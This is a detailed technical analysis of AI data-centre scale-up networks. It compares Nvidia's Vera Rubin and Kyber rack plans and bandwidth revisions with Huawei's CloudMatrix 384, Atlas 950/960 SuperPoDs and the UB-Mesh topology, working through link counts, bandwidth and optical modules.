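Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the CES trade show in January 2026 that the Vera Rubin platform was in full production, though it was not expected to arrive until the second half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO confirms Vera Rubin NVL72 is now in production*. By August, Nvidia had named five companies that had racks running, which were CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. The $20 billion of sales Nvidia reported in November is much better evidence of volume than any of the announcements.

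### The bandwidth revision of October 2026

In late October 2026, Nvidia lowered several of the rack's published figures. The older ones below come from its June 2026 datasheet.

| Vera Rubin NVL72 | June 2026 | Since late October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink per accelerator | 3.6 TB/s | 3.0 TB/s | −17% |
| NVLink per rack | 260 TB/s | 216 TB/s | −17% |
| Memory bandwidth per accelerator | 22 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | −13% |
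| Memory bandwidth per rack | 1,580 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s | −11% |
| Scale-out bandwidth per rack | 28.8 TB/s | 32.4 TB/s | +12.5% |
| BF16 computing speed | 288 petaflops | 288 petaflops | none |

The rack's memory capacity did not change either, as PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* reports. TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026) lists small cuts in computing speed, but the starting figures are for Nvidia's eight-accelerator server, not the rack. That server also had the largest cut, 26 percent of its memory bandwidth.

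Nvidia told the news site Wccftech, according to TecStudio, that the figures it published during development were preliminary targets for the architecture, and that the final figures reflect what the system sustains in qualified volume production. It also said that the independent benchmarks published so far had used the production specifications, so none of those results needs correcting.

The first part of the explanation is fair, since Nvidia marked every value in the June datasheet as preliminary and subject to change. But that datasheet came five months after Huang announced full production, and Nvidia still gave 3.6 and 260 terabytes a second on its NVLink page in August, when customers already had racks running. If the benchmarks used production specifications, the racks in use were slower than the published figures for months. Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth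 targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, says the company "quietly edited" the specification sheet.

The statement gives no technical cause. The cut is exactly one-sixth, which could come from lanes running a sixth slower or from accelerators using 30 of their 36 links. The second would be a change in configuration, not in hardware.

Scale-up bandwidth per accelerator doubled from the H100 to Blackwell, from 0.9 to 1.8 terabytes a second. Nvidia announced another doubling for Rubin, but the actual increase is 67 percent. Rubin's scale-up links were supposed to be nine times as fast as its scale-out links, but they are now less than seven times as fast.

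### NVL72, NVL144 and NVL576

The number in an Nvidia rack's name has sometimes counted GPU packages and sometimes dies. Blackwell and Rubin packages both contain two dies, each about as big as a chip-making machine can print in one exposure. In March 2025 Nvidia announced that it would count dies from Rubin onwards, and called the Vera Rubin rack the "NVL144". By January 2026 it had gone back to "NVL72".

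Kyber, a new rack design for the next generation, Rubin Ultra, went through a similar change. Nvidia originally planned 144 Rubin Ultra packages of four dies each and called the rack NVL576, as VRLA Tech's *Blackwell vs Rubin* still does. Nvidia now calls it the Kyber NVL144 and has used the name NVL576 for a different machine made of eight ordinary racks.

| Name | Machine | Packages | Dies | Racks with accelerators |
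|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVL72 | GB200 and Vera Rubin | 72 | 144 | 1 |
| NVL144 (2025) | Vera Rubin | 72 | 144 | 1 |
| NVL144 (2026) | Kyber | 144 | 288 with two-die packages, 576 with four | 1 |
| NVL576 (2024) | GB200 | 576 | 1,152 | 16 |
| NVL576 (2025) | Kyber | 144 | 576 | 1 |
| NVL576 (2026) | Eight racks of 72 | 576 | 1,152 with two-die packages | 8 |

One version of "NVL144" has twice as many packages as the other, and the versions of "NVL576" differ by a factor of four. Anyone comparing Nvidia's plans from different years has to check which version a source describes.

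### Kyber and its midplane

Kyber would double the domain to 144 accelerators, still linked by copper within a single rack. Nvidia would replace the cable spine with a midplane, a large circuit board in the middle of the rack. Compute trays plug into one side and switch trays into the other, at right angles to the compute trays. Every compute tray therefore crosses every switch tray, and signals travel only a short way through the board.

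In *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, a Chinese report on the project's troubles, 龙 writes that Nvidia gave up on cables because wiring 144 accelerators the old way would take more than 20,000 of them, add over 30 percent to the weight and weaken the signals badly. The cable count is plausible, because the total would be 20,736 if each accelerator needed 144 pairs, twice as many as now.

The midplane is hard to make. 龙 describes a 78-layer board made by pressing together three 26-layer boards, with copper lines no more than 25 micrometres wide and no more than 25 micrometres apart. Its materials include quartz cloth and PTFE (Teflon) because it has to carry lanes of 448 gigabits a second.

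On July 6, 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that these manufacturing problems had delayed Kyber by more than 12 months, to 2028. Huang had shown the rack on stage only three months earlier. The firm also reported that Nvidia had cancelled the four-die version of Rubin Ultra and would sell only a two-die version with about half the performance. Even if Kyber arrives on time, the rack will have about half its planned computing speed.

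Nvidia denied the delay within a day. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact on Nvidia's long-term rack* (Tu, 2026) also quotes suppliers in Taiwan who did not expect the issue to change Nvidia's chip plans or market position. A few days later the company still said its plans were unchanged (Li, 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*). Huang then told reporters that "our roadmap is intact", but he did not address the reported move from 2027 to 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*).

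Both accounts could be partly true, because SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to sell Rubin Ultra in the existing rack design, called Oberon. The chip could then appear on schedule in 2027 and the Kyber rack a year later. The firm's report gives a specific cause for the delay, and the board it describes would be hard for anyone to make in volume, whereas the denial is general. A delay therefore looks more likely than not, but the claim rests on one firm's sources, and the suppliers' comments to Tu do not confirm it. Nvidia had planned to release Kyber in the second half of 2027, so its absence from the market in early December 2026 is not evidence either way.

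### Two racks back to back

Nvidia also worked on a stopgap, the NVL72x2, which would have doubled the domain without a midplane by placing two Oberon racks back to back and joining them with copper NVLink. SemiAnalysis reported in the same posts that Nvidia had cancelled it after cloud companies objected strongly to the unusual layout and the amount of maintenance it would need.

They objected to running the machine, and SemiAnalysis mentions no problem with the signals. Copper can join two racks if they stand close enough, as the NVL36x2 had shown, but the cables then limit where the racks can go, and technicians still have to reach the trays. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, concludes that the two setbacks leave Nvidia with no proven way to scale Rubin Ultra beyond its current rack.

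### Copper inside the rack, light between racks

The 2026 version of the NVL576 would join eight Oberon racks. Each rack would keep its copper spine for the first layer of switches, and co-packaged optics would connect those switches to a second layer. According to 龙, Rubin Ultra would be the first generation in which Nvidia uses co-packaged optics in the scale-up network.

As with the GB200, a rack of 72 accelerators uses every port on its switch chips, so Nvidia would have to add switch chips or accept less bandwidth between racks than within them. A full-speed, two-layer network would need about three times as many switch chips per accelerator as the NVL72, unless the new chips have more ports. Co-packaged optics would reduce the power use that made the earlier designs unattractive, but they would not change the number of switch chips needed.

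SemiAnalysis expects the NVL576 to be late as well, or to ship only in small numbers, because the co-packaged optics are difficult to produce. It does not expect NVLink switches with built-in optics to be ready for general use until Feynman, the generation after Rubin Ultra. VRLA Tech dates Feynman to 2028. If SemiAnalysis is right about Kyber, Nvidia's 144-accelerator copper rack and its first widely available optical NVLink would arrive in the same year. Until then, SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to make up for the missing larger domains by selling more 72-accelerator racks.

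## Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is the kind of machine that Nvidia announced in 2022 and then dropped. It has one layer of switches inside each server and a second layer in separate racks, joined by optical links. Zuo and colleagues give the most detailed public description, including test results and design figures such as link speeds. SemiAnalysis published outside estimates two months earlier, which differ from Zuo and colleagues' figures on some points.

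### One machine, three networks

The machine has 384 Ascend 910C accelerators and 192 Kunpeng CPUs, Huawei's general-purpose processors. They sit in 48 servers, or nodes, each with eight accelerators and four CPUs. Each of the 12 compute racks holds four nodes.

An Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory. Zuo and colleagues put each of its two dies at 376 teraflops in BF16, so all 384 chips come to 289 petaflops. Xu's figure of up to 300 petaflops implies about 780 teraflops per chip, the number Tom's Hardware gives.

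The UnifiedBus (UB) network is the scale-up network and joins all the accelerators and CPUs. The RDMA network is the scale-out network and gives each accelerator 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second each way. When the machine serves a model, this network also carries data from the chips that process prompts to the chips that generate answers. The virtual private cloud (VPC) network is ordinary data-centre Ethernet and gives each node 400 gigabits a second for storage, management and users' requests. Huawei wants to eventually merge the RDMA and VPC networks, but it kept them separate so that the machine would fit into existing data centres.

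An accelerator in a GB200 NVL72 has the same 400 gigabits a second of scale-out bandwidth as an Ascend 910C, but more than twice the scale-up bandwidth. Nvidia's scale-up network is 18 times as fast as its scale-out network, while Huawei's is seven or eight times as fast, depending on how one counts the UB links.

The CPUs are on the UB network so that accelerators can use the CPUs' memory. Zuo and colleagues report that in an ordinary cluster, an accelerator reads CPU memory at about 256 gigabytes a second in its own server and about 25 in another server. On the CloudMatrix 384, they measured 151 gigabytes a second per die within a node and 147 between nodes. An operator can therefore send a user's request to any free chip, even if the stored data from earlier in the conversation are in another rack.

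The CPUs are a partial exception to the supernode's shared memory. Hu, Qin and colleagues at Peking University, Huawei and other institutions (*StrataCL*, 2026) report that by default a CPU cannot directly read the memory attached to a CPU in another node. They had to change the machine's firmware settings and its switches to allow it. Sending out a small update then took 7 or 8 microseconds, compared with 60 by way of an accelerator.

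### The first tier, inside a node

Each node has seven switch chips on its circuit board, and each accelerator die has seven UB links. These counts are consistent with a layout in which every die has one link to every switch chip in its node. Each link carries 224 gigabits, or 28 gigabytes, a second in each direction.

A node has 16 dies, so each switch chip has 16 links to the accelerators, with a combined bandwidth of 448 gigabytes a second. Another 16 links, with the same combined bandwidth, connect the chip to the second tier. Two accelerators in the same node can exchange data through a single switch chip, as any two can in Nvidia's rack.

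### The second tier, in the switch racks

The four switch racks hold 112 switch chips, which Huawei divides into seven groups of 16 called sub-planes. Each of a node's seven switch chips connects to a different sub-plane, with one link to each of the 16 chips there.

Each second-tier switch chip has 48 ports, one for each node. Each sub-plane has 16 of these chips, so it has 16 × 48 = 768 second-tier ports. Each of the 48 nodes has 16 uplinks in the sub-plane, so the links fill every port. The seven sub-planes together have 5,376 links between the tiers.

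This also explains why the supernode has 384 accelerators. Each second-tier switch chip has 48 ports and each node has eight accelerators, so the network can connect at most 48 × 8 accelerators. A larger supernode of this design would need switch chips with more ports, a third tier, or less bandwidth for each node.

A message to another node crosses three switch chips, one in its own node, one in the switch racks and one in the destination node. For any accelerator, 376 of the other 383 are outside its node, so if traffic spreads evenly, 98 percent of it takes this longer path.

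The machine has 448 switch chips, or 1.17 per accelerator, compared with 0.25 in the GB200 NVL72. The second tier accounts for part of the difference, and Huawei's switch chips also have less capacity. A second-tier chip carries 1.3 terabytes a second each way, while Nvidia's carries 3.6.

### How far the network is non-blocking

A node's eight accelerators can send 8 × 392 = 3,136 gigabytes a second, and its seven switch chips can pass 7 × 448 = 3,136 gigabytes a second up to the second tier. The accelerators can therefore all send to other nodes at full speed at once, and the second tier can deliver data to each node at the same rate. The second tier has no oversubscription, meaning that it has at least as much capacity as the tier below can fill.

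The uplinks match the bandwidth of the accelerators alone, without the CPUs. Each CPU has about 160 gigabytes a second of UB bandwidth, so the four in a node add 640 and bring the total to 3,776, 20 percent more than the uplinks can carry. Zuo and colleagues call the whole network non-blocking, but their figures support this only for the accelerators. If every CPU and accelerator sent data out of its node at full speed, some data would have to wait. The shortfall matters little as long as CPUs mostly store data for accelerators to fetch, because the CPUs and accelerators then seldom all send at full speed at once.

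A two-tier network also depends on good routing. Within a sub-plane, data can travel from one node to another through any of 16 switch chips. If two flows take the same chip, they share a link while another stands idle. For any pairing of senders and receivers, there are routes that avoid all collisions, but the routing has to find them. Nvidia's single layer has only one path through each switch chip, so it does not have this problem.

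Hu and colleagues tested two ways for a group of dies to share data. Every die can fetch from all the others at once, or the dies can pass data around a ring, each to its neighbour. Fetching directly was faster for small transfers, but the ring was faster above about 16 megabytes, which the team attributes to lower traffic between nodes and less contention.

### Measured speed between nodes

Zuo and colleagues compared transfers within a node with transfers between nodes, testing reads and writes for both accelerators and CPUs. In all four cases, bandwidth was less than 3 percent lower between nodes. A 512-byte message took 0.7 to 0.8 microseconds longer between nodes, for a total delay of 1.7 to 2.1 microseconds. They conclude that the supernode behaves almost like one large server.

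Hu and colleagues later measured a larger gap on the same type of machine. The table gives both sets of results for one die in one direction. The 2025 figures are for reads.

| Path | Zuo and colleagues, 2025 | Hu and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two dies of one chip | not in their comparison | 210 GB/s, 0.2 µs |
| Within a node | 167 GB/s, 1.2 µs | 170 GB/s, 0.7 µs |
| Between nodes | 164 GB/s, 1.9 µs | 150 GB/s, 2.1 µs |
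| Bandwidth lost between nodes | 2% | 12% |
| Delay added between nodes | 0.7 µs | 1.4 µs |

The two teams measured nearly the same delay between nodes, about 2 microseconds. They disagree mostly about the delay within a node, which was much shorter in the 2026 tests. Different test software is a likely cause, since reading remote memory with a direct instruction takes less time than setting up a copying engine. The difference in their bandwidth figures is harder to explain this way. Hu and colleagues have the more recent figures but also some reason to stress the bandwidth lost between nodes, because their software is designed to work around it, while Zuo and colleagues were presenting a product. A reasonable estimate of the loss is 2 to 12 percent, and even 12 percent is small next to the tenfold drop in an ordinary cluster.

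These tests do not show whether the network stays this fast when all 768 dies send at once, which would be the real test of a non-blocking design.

Huang Jin, a vice-president of Huawei's cloud business, described the delay inside the supernode as nanosecond-scale, according to 张 (2025, *华为云黄瑾:昇腾云CloudMatrix 384 超节点六大科技创新,定义下一代AI基础设施*). The measured delay between nodes is about 2,000 nanoseconds, which most engineers would give as 2 microseconds.

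### When the extra delay matters

Zuo and colleagues argue that AI work depends more on bandwidth than on delay, so an extra microsecond hardly matters. That may not hold for expert parallelism, where the messages are small. Their software transmits 7.5 kilobytes to send one token to one expert of DeepSeek-R1. At 150 gigabytes a second, the transfer takes 0.05 microseconds, and the delay is about 40 times as long.

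If a model has 60 layers with experts, and each token makes one trip to the experts and one trip back in every layer, an extra 0.8 microseconds per trip adds about 0.1 milliseconds per token. The larger figure of 1.4 microseconds adds 0.17 milliseconds. Huawei's system for DeepSeek-R1 takes just under 50 milliseconds per token at its normal setting, so the extra delay matters little for this kind of work.

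The supernode's advantage is smaller for exchanges with many steps, because each step has to wait for the one before. At 64 kilobytes, Hu and colleagues found that a ring exchange spent about 77 percent of its time on synchronisation, and that a direct exchange, which has only one step, was 4.5 times as fast. Software written for ordinary clusters often uses rings to reduce traffic on slow links, so it can waste much of a supernode's advantage until engineers rewrite it.

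### What it takes to fill the links

Moving data also uses up computing capacity. On an Ascend chip, the vector cores, which handle simpler arithmetic than the matrix cores, usually copy data between the network and memory. Hu and colleagues found that a die needs 24 of its 48 vector cores to reach 95 percent of its peak UB bandwidth, and those cores cannot compute while they copy. A separate engine on the chip can copy the data instead. With the team's software, it freed more than 95 percent of the core time but ran about 9 percent slower.

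Real exchanges are also slower than simple copies. When 32 dies in two nodes sent tokens to experts, Huawei's standard software moved 98 gigabytes a second per die. The new software raised this to 130, or 87 percent of the speed the team measured for a simple copy between nodes.

*Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (Huawei's xDeepServe team, 2025) reports how long complete messages take, including the time for the receiving chip to notice the data, copy them and confirm receipt. With two vector cores, messages under 1 megabyte took up to 20 microseconds, compared with 2 microseconds for the link alone. Using all 48 cores instead of two made a 9-megabyte transfer more than 2.5 times as fast.

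### Bandwidth per chip and in total

Each die has seven links that each carry 28 gigabytes a second in one direction, or 196 in total, so a chip with two dies has 392. Counting both directions, as Nvidia does, doubles this to 784 gigabytes a second. The 384 chips together have 301 terabytes a second, 2.3 times the 129.6 terabytes a second of a GB200 NVL72.

SemiAnalysis calculated that the CloudMatrix 384 has 2.1 times the total chip-to-chip bandwidth of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. Its comparison, which Tom's Hardware reproduces, lists one-way bandwidth of 2,800 gigabits (350 gigabytes) a second for each Ascend chip and 1,075,200 gigabits a second for the whole system.

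The two figures for the chip differ by a factor of exactly 1.12, the ratio of 224 to 200. Zuo and colleagues seem to count the raw speed of each link, 224 gigabits a second, which includes the coding overhead. SemiAnalysis counts the 200 gigabits left for data, as Nvidia does in its published figures. Huang Jin also used the lower number, giving the bandwidth between chips as 2.8 terabits a second, but the 0.8 terabytes a second that Xu's speech implies fits the higher one.

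If both machines are counted the same way, the ratio is 2.1 on either basis.

| Scale-up bandwidth | At 200 gigabits per link | At 224 gigabits per link |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, one direction | 350 GB/s | 392 GB/s |
| Ascend 910C, both directions | 700 GB/s | 784 GB/s |
| CloudMatrix 384, both directions | 269 TB/s | 301 TB/s |
| GB200 NVL72, both directions | 130 TB/s | 145 TB/s |
| Ratio of the two systems | 2.1 | 2.1 |

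The tests fit the lower rate, 200 gigabits per link, better. At that rate one die can send 175 gigabytes a second, and the fastest transfer either team measured inside a node was 170. At the higher rate, 170 would be only 87 percent of the limit, which is possible but less likely for a plain copy between two dies.

Huawei's total also exceeds that of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin rack, which Nvidia now lists at 216 terabytes a second. On the lower basis, the CloudMatrix 384 has about a quarter more aggregate bandwidth than the Rubin rack, although each of its chips has less than a quarter of a Rubin chip's bandwidth. The CloudMatrix's bisection bandwidth is half its aggregate, or about 134 terabytes a second.

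### Counting the optical modules

Patel and colleagues estimated that a CloudMatrix 384 needs 6,912 optical modules of 400 gigabits each. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Can Huawei’s CloudMatrix 384 Outpace Nvidia’s GB200?*, a summary of the SemiAnalysis work, splits the total into 5,376 modules for the scale-up network and 1,536 for scale-out. These modules are one reason the machine draws about four times the power of a GB200 NVL72.

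There are also 5,376 links between the two switch tiers, the same as the number of optical modules. Each link carries 200 gigabits per second in each direction, so one 400-gigabit module can serve two links. The links therefore need only 2,688 optical connections, each with a module at both ends, for a total of 5,376 modules.

Architects' Tech Alliance reaches the same total but wrongly describes a single tier of switches, with seven modules for each accelerator and as many at the switch end. Huawei describes two tiers. The error does not change the count because the links between the tiers of a non-blocking network carry as much data as the accelerators can send, so they need the same number of modules as the single-tier design.

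The error does affect estimates of how much copper the machine contains. Patel and colleagues wrote that it uses no copper, and Tom's Hardware repeated that all its internal links are optical. But the first-tier switch chips sit on the same board as the accelerators. If the links between them were optical too, the machine would need another 5,376 modules, and the total of 6,912 is too small to include them. Those short links are almost certainly copper lines on the board, and the optical links start where data leave the node. Even two nodes in the same rack communicate through the switch racks.

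If Huawei spreads the modules evenly, each node has 56 of them for scale-up, each compute rack 224 and each switch rack 672.

The other 1,536 modules belong to the scale-out network. Each of the 384 accelerators has one 400-gigabit link to a first layer of Ethernet switches, and another 384 links connect that layer to a second one. Each of these 768 links needs two modules. The number of scale-out modules depends on how a customer builds the surrounding cluster, so 5,376 is the better count for the supernode itself.

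Tom's Hardware describes the modules as 800-gigabit parts and calculates a total bandwidth of more than 5.5 petabits a second. Its own table contradicts this, since 2,688 connections at 400 gigabits carry exactly the 1,075,200 gigabits listed for scale-up. The module count is still an outside estimate, but it closely matches the topology Huawei published later.

### How many Huawei has deployed

Strictly, CloudMatrix 384 is the name of the cloud service that Huawei runs on the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD. According to 张, Huawei's cloud business had installed supernodes at three of its data-centre sites, in Ulanqab, Gui'an and Wuhu, by May 2025.

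In September 2025, Xu said Huawei had deployed more than 300 systems for over 20 customers. Huawei (2025) described them as shipped, which is a slightly weaker claim. *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026) reports that in July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, the company said more than 750 were in commercial use. It is unclear whether the latest count, more than 1,000 in September 2026, covers the same machines. TechNode applies it to Ascend 910C supernodes, while Xinhua's *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026) applies it to the whole Ascend series, which would include the newer Ascend 950 machines. Huawei added about 50 systems a month up to September 2025 and about 45 a month until July 2026, then at least 200 in the next two months. Deliveries may have sped up, but a broader definition could also explain part of the jump.

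All of these counts come from Huawei, but the estimated supply of chips was large enough to make them possible. If 1,000 systems each had the full 384 accelerators, they would contain 384,000 chips, or 768,000 dies. That is about a quarter of the 2.9 million dies that Patel and colleagues estimated TSMC had supplied for the Ascend 910B and 910C across 2024 and 2025. The true number of chips could be lower, because Xu described the SuperPoD as holding up to 384 and some customers may have bought smaller versions.

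## Huawei's Atlas 950 and 960 SuperPoDs

In September 2025 Huawei announced two much larger successors to the CloudMatrix 384, one with 8,192 chips and another with 15,488, but the largest supernode it has shown since then has 1,024. The bandwidth totals for these machines are also harder to interpret than the CloudMatrix's, because the new network probably does not let every chip reach every other at full speed.

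| | Atlas 950, announced | Atlas 950, shown | Atlas 960, announced | Atlas 960E, announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2025 | July 2026 | September 2025 | September 2026 |
| Chips | 8,192 | 1,024 | 15,488 | 4,096 |
| Cabinets for chips | 128 | 16 | 176 | not given |
| Cabinets for the network | 32 | not given | 44 | not given |
| FP8 speed, exaflops (thousands of petaflops) | 8 | 1 | 30 | 8 |
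| Total link bandwidth | 16.3 PB/s | about 2 PB/s (calculated) | 34 PB/s | not given |
| Planned sale | late 2026 | in commercial use by September 2026 | late 2027 | late 2027 |

### Where the totals come from

Xu said each Ascend 950 chip has 2 terabytes a second of link bandwidth, 2.5 times as much as the Ascend 910C. The Atlas 950 links 8,192 of these chips, for a total of 16,384 terabytes, or about 16.4 petabytes, a second. Xu gave the total as 16 petabytes at one point in his speech and 16.3 at another.

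The Atlas 960's total is harder to reproduce because Xu's statements about its chip are not quite consistent. He said the Ascend 960 would have twice as many interconnect ports as the Ascend 950. If the ports were equally fast, each chip would have 4 terabytes a second and the supernode 62 petabytes. But he also said the next chip, the Ascend 970, would reach 4 terabytes a second, double the Ascend 960's bandwidth. That puts the Ascend 960 at 2 terabytes a second and the supernode at 31 petabytes. The announced 34 petabytes works out to 2.2 terabytes per chip.

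The lower figures are more believable, since two of the three statements imply roughly 2 terabytes a second. The extra ports could still be real if each runs at about half the speed, which would let a chip connect directly to more neighbours without sending more data in total. Xu's other totals fit this reading, since the Atlas 960 would have nearly four times the computing speed and memory of the Atlas 950 but only about twice the link bandwidth, so each chip would have about half as much bandwidth per calculation.

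### What Huawei has shown and sold

Huawei first showed a working Atlas 950 in China at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC* (Zhang, Li and Zheng, 2026) described it beforehand as the industry's largest 1,024-card supernode. 陶 reports 16 cabinets, each with 64 accelerators and 16 CPUs, and says Huawei can expand the design to 8,192 chips. At 2 terabytes a second per chip, the machine shown would have about 2 petabytes a second of link bandwidth, an eighth of the announced total.

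The July machine's delay is hard to compare with Huawei's plan because Xu promised 2.1 microseconds between chips without saying whether he meant one way or a round trip. The machine's figure was 3 microseconds for a round trip. If Xu also meant a round trip, the machine's delay is longer than he promised.

Huawei may also need to do more than add cabinets to reach 8,192 chips. The July machine has a shared address space of 256 terabytes. Xu said the training version of the chip has 144 gigabytes of memory, so 1,024 chips hold 144 terabytes, which fits. A full Atlas 950 would have 1,152 terabytes, so Huawei would have to enlarge the address space or share only part of each chip's memory.

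Huawei had planned to start selling the 8,192-chip version in the fourth quarter of 2026. In March, Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* still gave that quarter for the commercial rollout, and Huawei Cloud (2025) had said its CloudMatrix service would grow from 384 cards to 8,192. By September 2026 Huawei was describing Ascend 950 supernodes as in commercial use at scale, but 董 and 白 reported that month that this generation had a maximum of 1,024 chips. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) repeated the 8,192 figure on October 1, but the system it described for an exhibition in Jinan had 1,024 chips in 16 cabinets.

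No public report of a delivered 8,192-chip system had appeared by early December 2026. Huawei could have installed one for a customer without announcing it, and the fourth quarter was not over. But Huawei had called the machine the most powerful in the world, so it would probably advertise the first delivery.

董 (2026) probably confused the Ascend 950 supernode with the older Ascend 910C supernode in *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布*, which says Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 Ascend 950 supernodes by September. 杨 and TechNode give that count for the 910C supernodes. At 1,024 chips each, that many Ascend 950 supernodes would contain over a million chips, which would be much faster progress than other reports show.

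The 15,488-chip Atlas 960 has an unclear future. Huawei's newer Atlas 960E has at most 4,096 chips, which 董 and 白 give as the maximum for the generation. But Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, still reported 15,488-chip Atlas clusters four days after Huawei launched the 960E.

### UnifiedBus 2.0

The CloudMatrix 384 uses the first version of UnifiedBus, and Huawei designed the second, UnifiedBus 2.0, for the Atlas 950. Huawei published the 2.0 specification in September 2025 and said it hoped other companies would build parts that use it (Huawei, 2025).

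An ordinary AI server uses PCIe to link its CPUs and accelerators, in addition to its scale-up and scale-out networks. UnifiedBus replaces all three with one protocol, so Huawei can put the same link controller into its accelerators, CPUs and some switches, and assign a chip's lanes to whichever connection needs them. The protocol supports both direct access to distant memory and larger transfers that run in the background.

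Xu said UnifiedBus links could run for more than 200 metres. Huawei also has a version of UnifiedBus that runs over Ethernet switches, and recommends it for joining supernodes into clusters. Under the 2025 plan, the Atlas 950 SuperCluster would have 64 supernodes and more than 520,000 chips.

### UB-Mesh

Six months before Xu's speech, Huawei's engineers published a design for a supernode of about 8,000 chips. In *UB-Mesh*, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025) begin by objecting to Clos networks like the CloudMatrix's, in which layers of switches give every chip equal bandwidth to every other. A Clos network suits any pattern of traffic, but it needs many switches and optical modules, and the traffic in training is far from even.

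Liao and colleagues analysed the traffic between chips for an in-house mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters. Tensor parallelism produced 53 percent of it, and sequence parallelism, which splits a long text across chips, produced another 44 percent. Expert, pipeline and data parallelism together accounted for about 3 percent. Tensor parallelism usually runs on 8 to 64 neighbouring chips, so most of the data travels only a short distance.

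UB-Mesh therefore gives each chip many fast links to its neighbours and few to distant chips. Most of the links run directly from chip to chip:

1. Eight chips share a board, and each connects to the other seven.
2. Eight boards share a rack. Each chip also connects to the chip in the same position on each of the other seven boards. It now has 14 direct neighbours, and it can reach any of the rack's 64 chips in at most two steps, with another chip passing the data on.
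3. Racks stand in groups of 16, arranged four by four. Each rack has direct links to the three others in its row and the three others in its column, which makes a group of 1,024 chips.
4. Large switches join the groups into a supernode of about 8,000 chips in 128 racks.

In a full mesh, every member of a group connects to every other. The first two steps make a two-dimensional full mesh and the third adds two more dimensions, so Liao and colleagues call the 1,024-chip group a 4D full mesh.

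Most of the hops are short enough for copper. Liao and colleagues estimate that about 87 percent of the cables would be passive copper of around a metre, 7 percent active copper of around 10 metres, and 6 percent optical. The design would use 98 percent fewer large switches and 93 percent fewer optical modules than a Clos network that gives every chip full bandwidth.

In simulations of training, the mesh inside the rack reached 93 to 96 percent of the speed of a Clos network. Replacing switches with direct links between racks slowed training by less than 1 percent more. Liao and colleagues checked their simulator against prototype hardware, but they did not train models on a full machine.

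The evidence for UB-Mesh is weakest on expert parallelism. Liao and colleagues simulated mixture-of-experts models with 16 and 32 experts, while DeepSeek-R1 has 256 in each layer that uses them. On the CloudMatrix 384, Huawei spread those 256 experts over 160 chips. In UB-Mesh the same arrangement would cover at least three racks, so much of the traffic would use the slower links between racks. Liao and colleagues describe ways to route such traffic over several paths at once, but give no test results for models with so many experts.

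Xu did not name the Atlas 950's topology in his speech, but it is probably a version of UB-Mesh. Both have 64 chips in a rack and 8,192 chips in 128 racks, and the machine shown in July is the size of one 16-rack UB-Mesh group. The link speed also matches, since a UB-Mesh chip has 72 lanes at 112 gigabits a second each, or 2.0 terabytes a second counting both directions. The Atlas 950 differs in at least one way. Tao describes fibre between the cabinets, where the 2025 design had some active copper.

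If the lane count is right, Huawei bases its bandwidth figures on the raw speed of each lane, as it seems to do for the CloudMatrix. At the 100 gigabits a second per lane left for data, an Ascend 950 would have 1.8 terabytes a second of bandwidth and the full Atlas 950 about 14.7 petabytes a second.

### Is the Atlas 950 non-blocking?

A UB-Mesh supernode's network is blocking, because by default only 16 of each chip's 72 lanes leave the rack. The 64 chips in a rack together have 1,024 outgoing lanes. The six direct links to other racks take 128 lanes each, or 768 in total, which would leave 256 lanes for the large switches, or four per chip.

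The table applies this split to the Atlas 950, at 2 terabytes a second per chip.

| Bandwidth available for | Lanes per chip | Per chip | All 8,192 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All links | 72 | 2 TB/s | 16.4 PB/s |
| Traffic leaving the rack | 16 | 0.44 TB/s | 3.6 PB/s |
| Traffic leaving the 16-rack group | 4 | 0.11 TB/s | 0.9 PB/s |

A non-blocking supernode of this size would have a bisection bandwidth of 8.2 petabytes a second, half its aggregate bandwidth. With four lanes per chip between groups, the bisection bandwidth would be about 0.46 petabytes a second, less than 3 percent of the aggregate.

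Chips cannot use their full aggregate bandwidth for evenly spread traffic inside a rack either. Each chip connects directly to 14 others, and data for the remaining 49 must cross two links. Data crosses 1.78 links on average, so the 56 lanes per chip that stay in the rack can carry only as much new data as 31 or 32 lanes would without forwarding, or about 0.9 terabytes a second per chip. In a switched network like Nvidia's, a chip can fill all its links with its own data.

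The real machine may have more bandwidth between cabinets than this. Four lanes per chip would need only 64 of the 2025 design's large switch chips, which have 512 lanes each. Huawei plans 32 network cabinets, and two switch chips in each seems too few, although the cabinets may also hold optical equipment. If all 16 outgoing lanes per chip ran to the switches, the bisection bandwidth would be about 1.8 petabytes a second. Huawei can also change how many lanes run between racks. Liao and colleagues tested up to 32 per chip, which would still give only 3.6 petabytes a second.

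A fully non-blocking Atlas 950 is unlikely because of the number of optical modules it would need. Each chip sends 8 terabits a second, which would fill ten 800-gigabit modules, and the far ends of those links would need another ten. A single optical layer for 8,192 chips would therefore need about 164,000 modules.

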